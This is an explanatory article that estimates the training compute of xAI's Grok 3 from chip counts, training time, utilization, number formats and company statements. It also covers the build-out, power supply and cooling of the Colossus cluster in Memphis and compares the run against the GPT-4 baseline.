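# Grok 3 and Grok 4 as evidence on AI training scale after GPT-4

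## Training compute and how outsiders estimate it

The American company xAI released the large language models Grok 3 and Grok 4 in February and July 2025. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. The company trained both models on Colossus, a cluster of Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and promoted the scale of their training. In its launch post, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), xAI claimed "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models". For Grok 4, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning, a second kind of training, "at pretraining scale".

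Those claims matter because there had been little evidence of larger training runs for two years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Almost two years later, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that AI progress appeared to have stalled because nobody had yet put much more compute into a single model. Training compute did not always grow after that, either. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of training runs, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had used less compute for one flagship than for the one before. Most developers publish nothing that would settle how much compute they used, but xAI talked about its chips and its schedule, so outsiders can at least attempt an estimate.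 In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest training run it knew of.

### What the word covers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, describes a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. People also count in H100-hours, meaning one Nvidia H100 chip running for one hour, though the amount of useful arithmetic done in an hour varies a lot.

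In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and is adjusted to produce more attempts like those that scored well. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

Test-time compute is the compute a finished model uses when it answers. xAI's headline score for Grok 3 on a 2025 mathematics competition, 93.3%, came from taking the consensus of 64 attempts at each problem. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) describes a "heavy" version of Grok 4 in which several agents work on a problem together. Both methods raise scores without adding to training compute, so a comparison between two models has to hold test-time compute fixed.

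By convention, the figure also covers only the final run, which produces the released model. It excludes failed attempts and small-scale experiments, which are expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. Training compute is therefore a decent measure of the size of a model's training run but a poor measure of the company's total effort to develop the model.

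### Counting chips and time

The first way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × seconds of training

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into arithmetic the model requires. At an MFU of 40%, 100,000 H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

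The peak rate published by the manufacturer depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less memory traffic to move, so the same chip can perform about twice as many FP8 operations per second. For the H100, Lockwood lists 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. However, FP8 has larger rounding errors, which make it harder to keep a long training run stable.

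NVIDIA's datasheets list 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explains in the footnote that these rates assume sparsity (the chip skips multiplications by zero) and halve without it. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, sparsity is relevant only to running a finished model. The listed BF16 rate is therefore the usable FP8 rate, and anyone who puts it into the formula for a BF16 run doubles the answer.

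Patel and Nishball reported that AI labs were reaching an MFU of 40% in 16-bit formats and 35% in FP8 on very large runs. With the FP8 figures, the chips in the example above would yield about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same 100 days, 1.75 times as much. Epoch AI does not correct for this difference. Its documentation page, *Estimation*, states that an operation counts as one operation whatever the format. An FP8 run will therefore look bigger than a BF16 run of equal length, though the model may not have learned correspondingly more.

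Outsiders usually have to guess MFU. It falls short of 100% because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and because some part of a cluster this size is always broken. Patel and Nishball calculated that even if each network link lasted five years on average, a new 100,000-chip cluster would have its first link failure after about 26 minutes. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. That range is fairly narrow, so guessing MFU adds little error to an estimate if the chips, the format and the duration are all public.

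Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is harder to estimate for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating rollouts one token at a time, which leaves their arithmetic units idle while data is fetched from memory. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in its appendix, against 15 to 35% for pretraining (on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections). The difference between their two ranges for reinforcement learning reflects how little people outside the labs know. An H100-hour of reinforcement learning may well involve several times less arithmetic than an H100-hour of pretraining, so a company that splits its chip time evenly between the two probably uses more FLOP on pretraining.

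### Counting parameters and tokens

The second way ignores the hardware and asks how much arithmetic the model itself demands:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. On the backward pass, the training procedure works out how to change the model. For each layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how the error depends on the layer's input. It needs the second result to continue the calculation into the layer before. Each of these computations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6.

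The formula counts only active parameters because some models use mixture of experts, a design in which the model contains many parallel blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. The other blocks do no arithmetic for that token. For example, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and its base model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would wrongly give almost thirty times that.

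Epoch AI prefers this method when the inputs are available because it doesn't require guessing utilization. The formula is still approximate. It omits some of the attention computation for long texts, and its factor of 6 applies to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, generating a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from that rollout takes additional compute. Nobody can apply the formula to reinforcement learning without knowing how many rollouts the developer generated and how many it discarded.

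### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses neither hardware nor model size, outsiders can estimate training compute from scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), because models trained with more compute tend to score better. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks as its final estimate.

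To check the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third below the true figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

The method also overstates the training compute of newer models, and this bias grows with time. Better algorithms and data let them reach a given score with less compute than the older models used to fit the curves. Epoch AI does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which get part of their score from test-time compute.

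A worse problem is circular reasoning. An analyst who infers a model's compute from its scores can't then use that model as evidence of how compute affects scores. Epoch AI warns against this and flags such entries in its database so that users can filter them out. It based its Grok 3 estimate on training time, hardware and company statements, which accounts for much of the model's value as evidence.

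### What the scaling law predicts

The reason anyone expected larger runs to pay off is a regularity in pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a power law in compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, used with a well-chosen mix of model size and data, C₀ is a fitted constant, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Because the exponent is only 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

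*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, refined this by adding a floor to the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Its fit implies that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.15, or roughly 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. This exponent describes only the part above the floor, whereas the earlier one describes the whole loss. Both versions of the law predict diminishing returns, so a modest gain from a tenfold run isn't evidence that the law has failed.

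The scaling law predicts only a model's loss on text, which is loosely related to its benchmark scores. Within one family of models, built with the same methods and data, scores do follow compute fairly predictably; Epoch AI cites GPT-4's coding performance as an example. Across developers, scores only correlate with compute. Scores also have a ceiling, so the same cut in loss might add many points on a benchmark where models get half the answers right and almost none where they already get 95%. Both teams fitted their formulas to pretraining, so the formulas don't predict what reinforcement learning adds.

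### The GPT-4 baseline

Claims about growth since GPT-4 usually start from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI used the hardware method, which relies on the number of chips and the length of the run, neither of which OpenAI has ever published. The details trace back to a leak published by Patel and Wong (2023) in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They said only that they had gathered their information "from many sources", and other people soon spread their paywalled numbers online.

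The figures for GPT-4 are at least consistent with each other. Patel and Nishball later gave about 20,000 A100s (the generation before the H100, with a BF16 peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s) for 90 to 100 days, and a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies an MFU of 40 to 44%. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of the leak, gives 25,000 chips at 32 to 36%, which comes to the same total. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts, with two in use at a time, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. The repost puts the active parameters at 280 billion, so the second formula gives a similar total of 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

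This is weaker support than it looks, because every input comes from the same leak, and whoever compiled it may have derived some of the numbers from the others. Epoch AI's labels for the estimate are cautious but not quite consistent. It uses "low-precision" in its list of large models, while its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of the "speculative" class, where the 90% interval extends by a factor of 31 in each direction.

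A factor of 31 seems to overstate the uncertainty. At the bottom of that range, GPT-4 would have used about as much compute as the smallest Llama 3 model, which seems unlikely. At the top, it would have needed far more compute than the reported chips could deliver, since 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 100 days produce only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* attributes a more plausible range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to Epoch AI. Even so, any multiple comparing a later model's compute with GPT-4's is a ratio of two estimates, and the GPT-4 estimate could be off by a factor of two or three.

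## How xAI built the Colossus cluster, 2024 to early 2025

xAI built Colossus inside a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share offering, calls the site its "flagship data center". Nearly everything outsiders know about the chips inside comes from Musk's posts on X, from xAI, and from companies that sold it equipment. The power supply and the cooling are easier to check. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains, satellite images show substations, turbines and chillers, but they can't show chips.

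### The first 100,000 chips

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline of the site based on satellite images, filings and company statements, dates the first construction, a new road, to 24 April 2024. xAI dates the groundbreaking to May.

On 22 July, Musk posted that training had started at about 4:20 that morning. Converge Digest's *xAI Activates 'Project Colossus' in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) reproduces the post, which mentions "100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric". The full 100,000 were almost certainly not running yet. SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's chip research firm, estimated that about 32,000 were, and expected the rest by the end of the year, according to Data Center Dynamics.

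Electricity limited how many chips the site could run. The grid supplied only 8 megawatts (MW). According to Tom's Hardware, Patel then noticed 14 mobile generators in satellite images, each able to supply 2.5 MW, which brought the total to 43 MW. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need 139 MW, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 43 MW would run about 31,000 chips. Epoch AI's count for 11 August is lower, at 25,000.

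Musk announced on 2 September that all 100,000 GPUs had come online over the weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back gives 3 May, which agrees with xAI's date for the groundbreaking. Hetzner (2024) says in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI picked the site only in June, but that can't be right if work was already under way.

NVIDIA (2024) gave a second figure in October, saying that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. Since training started on 22 July, the first rack must have arrived in early July. Only the first part of the cluster was working after those 19 days, although Tom's Hardware mistakenly wrote that xAI had set up the whole supercomputer in that time.

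Even 122 days is much shorter than the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives as the usual time for a data center. xAI saved time by starting with an existing building and by renting generators before the grid connection was ready. Hetzner reported that xAI also took over some chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

### The second 100,000 chips

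xAI says it then doubled the cluster in another 92 days. Counting from 2 September, that gives 3 December 2024. This fits an entry in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, which mentions some evidence that the larger cluster was running by 4 December.

However, the timeline in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* puts the end of the doubling in February 2025, 276 days after the groundbreaking. The two building phases add up to only 214 days, which leaves 62 days unaccounted for. Perhaps the 92-day second phase ran from early November to early February, which would roughly fit NVIDIA's statement on 28 October that the doubling was in progress. It is safest to say that xAI finished between early December and mid-February. According to Epoch AI, xAI was reporting jobs on more than 150,000 chips by 17 February.

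Sources also disagree about the type of chip. Musk's September post promised "200k (50k H200s)". The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but more memory. Converge Digest took the post to mean that 50,000 H200s would double a cluster of 100,000 chips, though 50,000 chips would add only half. Hetzner reconciled the figures by describing the H200 as about twice as powerful. Lockwood says xAI added 100,000 H200s. Musk later gave a breakdown of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, so the expansion must have been 50,000 of each. xAI's own page gives 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another. These discrepancies change a compute estimate by no more than about 10%, because the two chips have the same peak rate.

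At the launch of Grok 3, xAI said that pretraining had finished in early January 2025, as Teslarati reported. The first 100,000 chips were therefore in place for the last four months of pretraining. The second 100,000, which doubled the cluster, were there for about a month at most, and possibly not at all. Multiplying 200,000 chips by the full length of the pretraining run therefore overestimates the compute used for pretraining. Training after pretraining could have used the larger cluster.

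xAI later added about 30,000 GB200s, from Nvidia's next generation of chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, give the same mix of roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counts this as equal to 276,000 H100s, because each GB200 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second. It dates the addition to 22 July 2025, the month xAI released Grok 4, so the new chips probably did little of that model's training.

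Epoch AI's estimate then drops to 209,000 H100-equivalents for September and October 2025, after xAI removed some of its chillers, and recovers in November. xAI presumably still had the chips, but Epoch AI counts only those the site could power and cool. When Anthropic leased the site in 2026, it put the total at more than 220,000 chips, close to the 230,000 implied by the earlier statements.

### Finding the power

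It's reasonable to believe that xAI had installed and connected 100,000 chips by early September 2024, but it's much less certain that it could run them all at full power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, had offered 50 MW from August at the earliest. Adding the 14 generators and the original 8 MW gives at most 93 MW, enough for about 67,000 chips. xAI was bringing in more generators at the time, and Lockwood lists at least one 16 MW gas turbine, so it may have had enough power for the rest.

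Patel had expected a new 150 MW substation by the end of 2024. Epoch AI describes it as "almost connected" in a satellite image from 6 March 2025. If that is right, the grid could have supplied less than half of the power the first 100,000 chips needed throughout Grok 3's pretraining, and on-site gas generation must have covered most of the rest.

By May 2025, the city's utility said it was delivering 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation. But xAI had 200,000 chips by then, which needed 278 MW before counting cooling, so it still relied on gas for about half its power. The utility planned to add another 150 MW that autumn through one more substation.

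Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site by April 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reports that permits offered to xAI in 2024 covered only 15 temporary turbines, though elsewhere it calls the installation "unpermitted". After local people complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the rented turbine capacity at the site at about 240 MW, equivalent to 15 turbines of 16 MW each.

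These power figures put an upper limit on how many chips could run, but they can't confirm xAI's count. Epoch AI's method of estimating power from the cooling equipment gives a range of 200 to 500 MW for the site, enough for 144,000 to 360,000 H100s at 1.39 kW per chip.

### Making the chips work as one system

A single H100 at 40% MFU would need almost 1,700 years to perform the arithmetic estimated for GPT-4. To finish in weeks, a developer has to split the work among many chips. The model is too big for one chip's memory, so the developer spreads each copy over a group of chips and sets up many such groups. Each group processes different text and calculates how the model should change. The groups then average their results over the network, and every copy makes the same update.

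The next training step can't begin until the update is finished, so the slowest chip delays all the others. A single crash can stop the whole job. This is why 100,000 chips on one fast network are more useful for pretraining than the same number spread across ten ordinary data centers.

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) is the most detailed public description of the hardware. Kennedy discloses that Supermicro, which supplied about half of the racks, sponsored the tour, and that Musk and his team had to approve it. The article is a decent source for what the equipment is, but not for how well it performs.

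Each server holds eight H100s, and each rack holds eight servers. Eight racks make a group of 512 chips, and the original cluster has four halls of about 25,000 chips each. Every chip has its own network card, which transfers 400 gigabits per second. The cards use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the second server's main processor.

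Many supercomputers use a specialized network called InfiniBand, but xAI chose Ethernet, with three layers of switches. On standard Ethernet, several large transfers can end up on the same link while other links sit idle. NVIDIA sold xAI a version that spreads traffic across the links. By NVIDIA's own account, it sustained 95% of the network's capacity during Grok training, against 60% for standard Ethernet. The 95% figure measures use of the network, not MFU.

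It is uncertain whether all four halls could work on one job. Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI hadn't designed them to run as a single system. Musk's phrase "single RDMA fabric" contradicts this, as does the later statement about jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which wouldn't fit in one or two halls of that size, but both claims come from xAI. Even if the rumors are true, a joint run might still have been possible. Groups of chips in different halls could each train a copy of the model and exchange only their updates, which takes less bandwidth than splitting one copy between halls.

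Failures are routine at this scale. R&D World, reporting on the Grok 3 launch, lists mismatched firmware, bad cables and transistors that occasionally flipped. Developers typically protect against crashes by regularly saving a checkpoint, a full copy of the state of training, and restarting from the latest one. If a developer saves once an hour, an average crash loses half an hour of work, which on 100,000 chips is 50,000 H100-hours. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save takes time. Outsiders don't know how often xAI saved or how much time it lost.

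Running the chips in step also strains the power supply. Thousands of them compute at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so the site's demand jumps and falls within milliseconds. According to Kennedy, xAI put Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries) between the power supply and the servers to absorb these swings. The batteries don't generate power, so they didn't reduce the overall power shortage.

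The other physical problem is heat. At 1.39 kilowatts per chip, a rack of 64 gives off nearly 90 kilowatts. xAI runs liquid through metal blocks mounted on the chips, and a heat exchanger in each rack transfers the heat to the building's water supply. Fans cool the remaining parts, and a radiator in the rack's rear door captures their heat. Chillers outside cool the water before it returns. The city's utility estimated that Colossus would need up to a million gallons of water a day.

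### GPT-4's compute in six days

The hardware formula shows how big a step this was. With 100,000 H100s, a BF16 peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each and an MFU of 40%, the cluster would perform:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so repeating it would take:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 530,000 seconds, or about six days

OpenAI reportedly needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. With the 32,000 or so chips that xAI had in July 2024, the same training would have taken about 19 days. The full 100,000 chips would need about six days, or eight at an MFU of 30%. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is a bigger source of uncertainty. If it is wrong by a factor of three, the full cluster could need anywhere from two to 18 days. Even 18 days is short for a pretraining run, so xAI had enough hardware to go far beyond GPT-4's training compute.

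### Colossus and its rivals

Musk called Colossus "the most powerful AI training system in the world" in September 2024. Epoch AI's database lists several others that came close:

| Cluster | Chips | When it was running | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | 100,000 H100s | September 2024 | Musk's statement |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, Arizona | about 100,000 H100s | October 2024, with perhaps 75,000 by mid-2024 | Satellite images and analysts' estimates |
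| Meta, United States | slightly more than 100,000 H100s | October 2024 | Earnings call and press reports |
| Oracle, available to rent | 65,536 H200s | November 2024 | Product announcement |
| xAI, Memphis, after the doubling | 200,000 H100s and H200s | Between December 2024 and February 2025 | Statements by Musk and xAI |

Going by these dates, xAI's initial lead over OpenAI and Meta lasted a month or two, which is less than the uncertainty about when each cluster started running. In July 2024, when xAI had about 32,000 chips, OpenAI may already have had more than twice as many in Arizona. Epoch AI warns that almost everything about the Arizona site is inference or rumor. The Oracle cluster is also doubtful, because Oracle may have been advertising the largest size it could build.

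The doubling gave xAI a much clearer lead, since Colossus now had about twice as many chips as any other cluster in the table. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still considered it the largest fully operational cluster able to work as one system. They left out Google, which trains models across several data centers at once, so a ranking of single sites doesn't show which company could put the most compute into one model.

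xAI trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 H100s, according to Hetzner, so it had nearly seven times as many for its next model even before it doubled the size of Colossus.

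## How large the Grok 3 training run was

xAI has described the size of Grok 3's training run only by comparing it with other models. Most of its comparisons involve a factor of ten, but the baseline changes from one statement to the next.

### What xAI said

Musk wrote on X, "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2," as quoted in Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. xAI later dated the end of pretraining to early January 2025, as Junge also noted in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. At the launch event on 17 February, xAI's researchers said 10 to 15 times Grok 2's compute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Two days later, xAI's release post compared the new model with unnamed "previous state-of-the-art models" instead of Grok 2.

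The post's benchmark tables set Grok 3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, so those two are natural candidates for the unnamed baseline. GPT-4 is another. Taking Epoch AI's estimates for the older models, the claims come out as follows:

| Statement | Baseline | Estimated compute of the baseline (FLOP) | Implied compute of Grok 3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's post: 10 times | Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
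| Launch event: 10 to 15 times | Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Release post: 10 times | GPT-4, if xAI meant that | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Release post: 10 times | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if xAI meant that | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Release post: 10 times | GPT-4o, if xAI meant that | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

The release post is the weakest of these statements because xAI must have been guessing at the baseline for its comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are rough because they come from benchmark scores.

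xAI does know how much compute it used for Grok 2, so its comparisons with that model should be more reliable. However, it isn't always clear whether "compute" means the total number of operations or the speed of the cluster. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, covered the same launch event and applied the multiple to the hardware: Colossus was ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer, and Musk thought the real value might be closer to 15. Musk had also posted in September 2024 that Grok 3 was training with "10X, soon 20X" the compute of Grok 2. That sounds like a rate, since xAI was about to double the number of chips. If Grok 2 had about 15,000 H100s, then 100,000 chips are 6.7 times as many and 200,000 are 13 times as many, so a claim of 10 to 15 times could easily have started out as a description of the cluster.

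The difference matters because a cluster ten times as fast performs ten times as many operations only if it runs for the same length of time. Musk's post about the end of pretraining is the most useful statement because it gives a multiple for a finished stage of training and names the baseline. The launch claims may also include some of the later training. According to the release post, Grok 3 was "still in training" and had already been through reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale".

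### Estimating the run from chips and time

The hardware formula gives an estimate that doesn't depend on any of these multiples. A reasonable base case is 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at an MFU of 40% in BF16. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 15 times the estimate for GPT-4. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their base values.

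| Input changed | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| 67,000 chips | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 133,000 chips on average | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 20 |
| 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 125 days | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 20 |
| MFU of 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 11 |
| MFU of 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 18 |
| FP8 instead of BF16 | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

The low chip figure is the number xAI could have powered with the grid supply available in August 2024 and the first 14 generators. The high figure assumes that the second 100,000 chips joined the run for the last 30 days, which probably didn't happen. In the release post, xAI said it was "preparing to train even larger models on our 200,000 GPU cluster", which suggests that it hadn't yet used the full cluster for pretraining. It also credited the "expanded" cluster with advancing Grok 3's reasoning, so the extra chips probably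 went to reinforcement learning.

The length of the run is less certain. A 90-day run ending in early January would have started in early October, but nobody at xAI has publicly given that as the start date. Musk said that training on Colossus began on 22 July, without saying which model it was for. According to his post about "10X, soon 20X", Grok 3 was already in training on 21 September. If he meant the final run, it lasted at least 106 days, which would raise the base case to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but if he meant trial runs, 90 days is still possible. The 125 days in the table run from 2 September, when Musk said all 100,000 chips were online, to about 5 January.

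Buntz reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, close to the 216 million in the base case. That would be 83 days on 100,000 chips. But Buntz cites Wikipedia for the figure, and its origin is unclear. It may come from multiplying the number of chips by a guess at the number of days, in which case it doesn't independently support the calculation above.

Buntz's comparison figures are more helpful. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI puts that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the compute by the chip time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, or an MFU of 34%. At that rate, xAI's cluster would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An MFU of 40% may be too high for Grok 3, because the formula counts calendar days, so any time the cluster spent recovering from crashes lowers the average. xAI was also using new hardware at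 a scale it had never attempted.

The number format makes the biggest difference. Using FP8 doubles the estimate if the MFU stays at 40%. At the 35% MFU that Patel and Nishball reported for FP8, the total would be 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26 times GPT-4's. Not all of that increase would necessarily have improved the model.

The total is 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all three BF16 inputs are at their low values and 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all three are at their high values, but they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

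### Epoch AI's higher estimate

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3's training used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times its figure for GPT-4 and about 1.5 times the base case. By this estimate, Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

Epoch AI's stated method is much the same as the one above. It estimated Grok 3's training compute from the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Musk, and estimated Grok 2's 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same way. It labels both figures "high-precision". If that label matches the most confident of the three classes in Epoch AI's documentation, the 90% interval for Grok 3 extends by a factor of three in each direction, from 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The base case is well inside this interval. Its upper end is unrealistic for a BF16 run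 because 100,000 H100s would have had to run at their full peak rate from 22 July until early January.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% MFU in BF16, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so they would take 135 days to reach that total. About 125 days passed between 2 September and early January. In the six weeks before 2 September, xAI had roughly 30,000 chips running, which adds the equivalent of 13 days on the full cluster. The total is 138 days, or 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

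Epoch AI's figure is about what Colossus could have produced if xAI had put every working chip into one pretraining run from the first day to the last. That seems too high for a central estimate. Developers usually need a lot of compute for experiments, and xAI had to test its software on the new cluster before starting a long run, though it could have done some of this work on its older chips. The other way to reach the same total is to train in FP8, which would take only 77 days at an MFU of 35%.

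Epoch AI's later work on Grok 4 makes the BF16 reading harder to accept. Epoch AI scaled up from what it knew about Grok 3 to estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total. But at 40% MFU in BF16, Grok 3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 323 million H100-hours, and the smaller run can't have used more chip time than the larger one built up from it. The two estimates are consistent only if Epoch AI assumed FP8 or an unusually high MFU for at least one of them. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that its own point estimates are very uncertain.

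Part of the gap might also come from counting different stages of training. Epoch AI says in its documentation that its figures cover total training compute and that it records fine-tuning separately, but it's unclear which of these includes Grok 3's reinforcement learning. About six weeks passed between the end of pretraining and the launch. If xAI spent all of that time on reinforcement learning with 150,000 chips at an MFU of 10%, that would have added about 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Getting from 3.1 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period would take all 200,000 chips at an MFU of about 20%, the top of the range Denain and Wu consider plausible.

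### The case for 3 × 10²⁶

Musk's post implies a lower number than Epoch AI's. If Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much is 3.0 × 10²⁶, or about 14 times GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3 differ by a factor of 15, which is the top of the range xAI gave at the launch. Musk said ten when pretraining finished, although he had good reason to advertise the larger multiple.

xAI's multiples are also weak evidence that the run used BF16 rather than FP8. A 90-day FP8 run would total 5.4 to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 18 to 21 times the estimate for Grok 2, and xAI never claimed a total that large. Musk's September post did say "20X", but that was a prediction he made before xAI had installed the second 100,000 chips. The evidence is weak because "10X" may be only a rough way of saying "an order of magnitude".

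The hardware estimate and the Grok 2 multiple both depend on a guess about how efficiently xAI runs its chips, so they are not independent confirmations of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% MFU in BF16, 15,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform the 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 2. With 6.7 times as many chips, Grok 3 would reach ten times that compute in about 88 days, close to the 90 days of the base case. If the real MFU was 20% for both models, the same training times would still give a ratio of ten, but both totals would be half as large.

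For the same reason, the estimates of 3.0 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ differ mostly in whether pretraining took around three months or four and a half. A start date from xAI would largely settle this, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the MFU, which has to be checked separately.

### Checking against 3 trillion parameters

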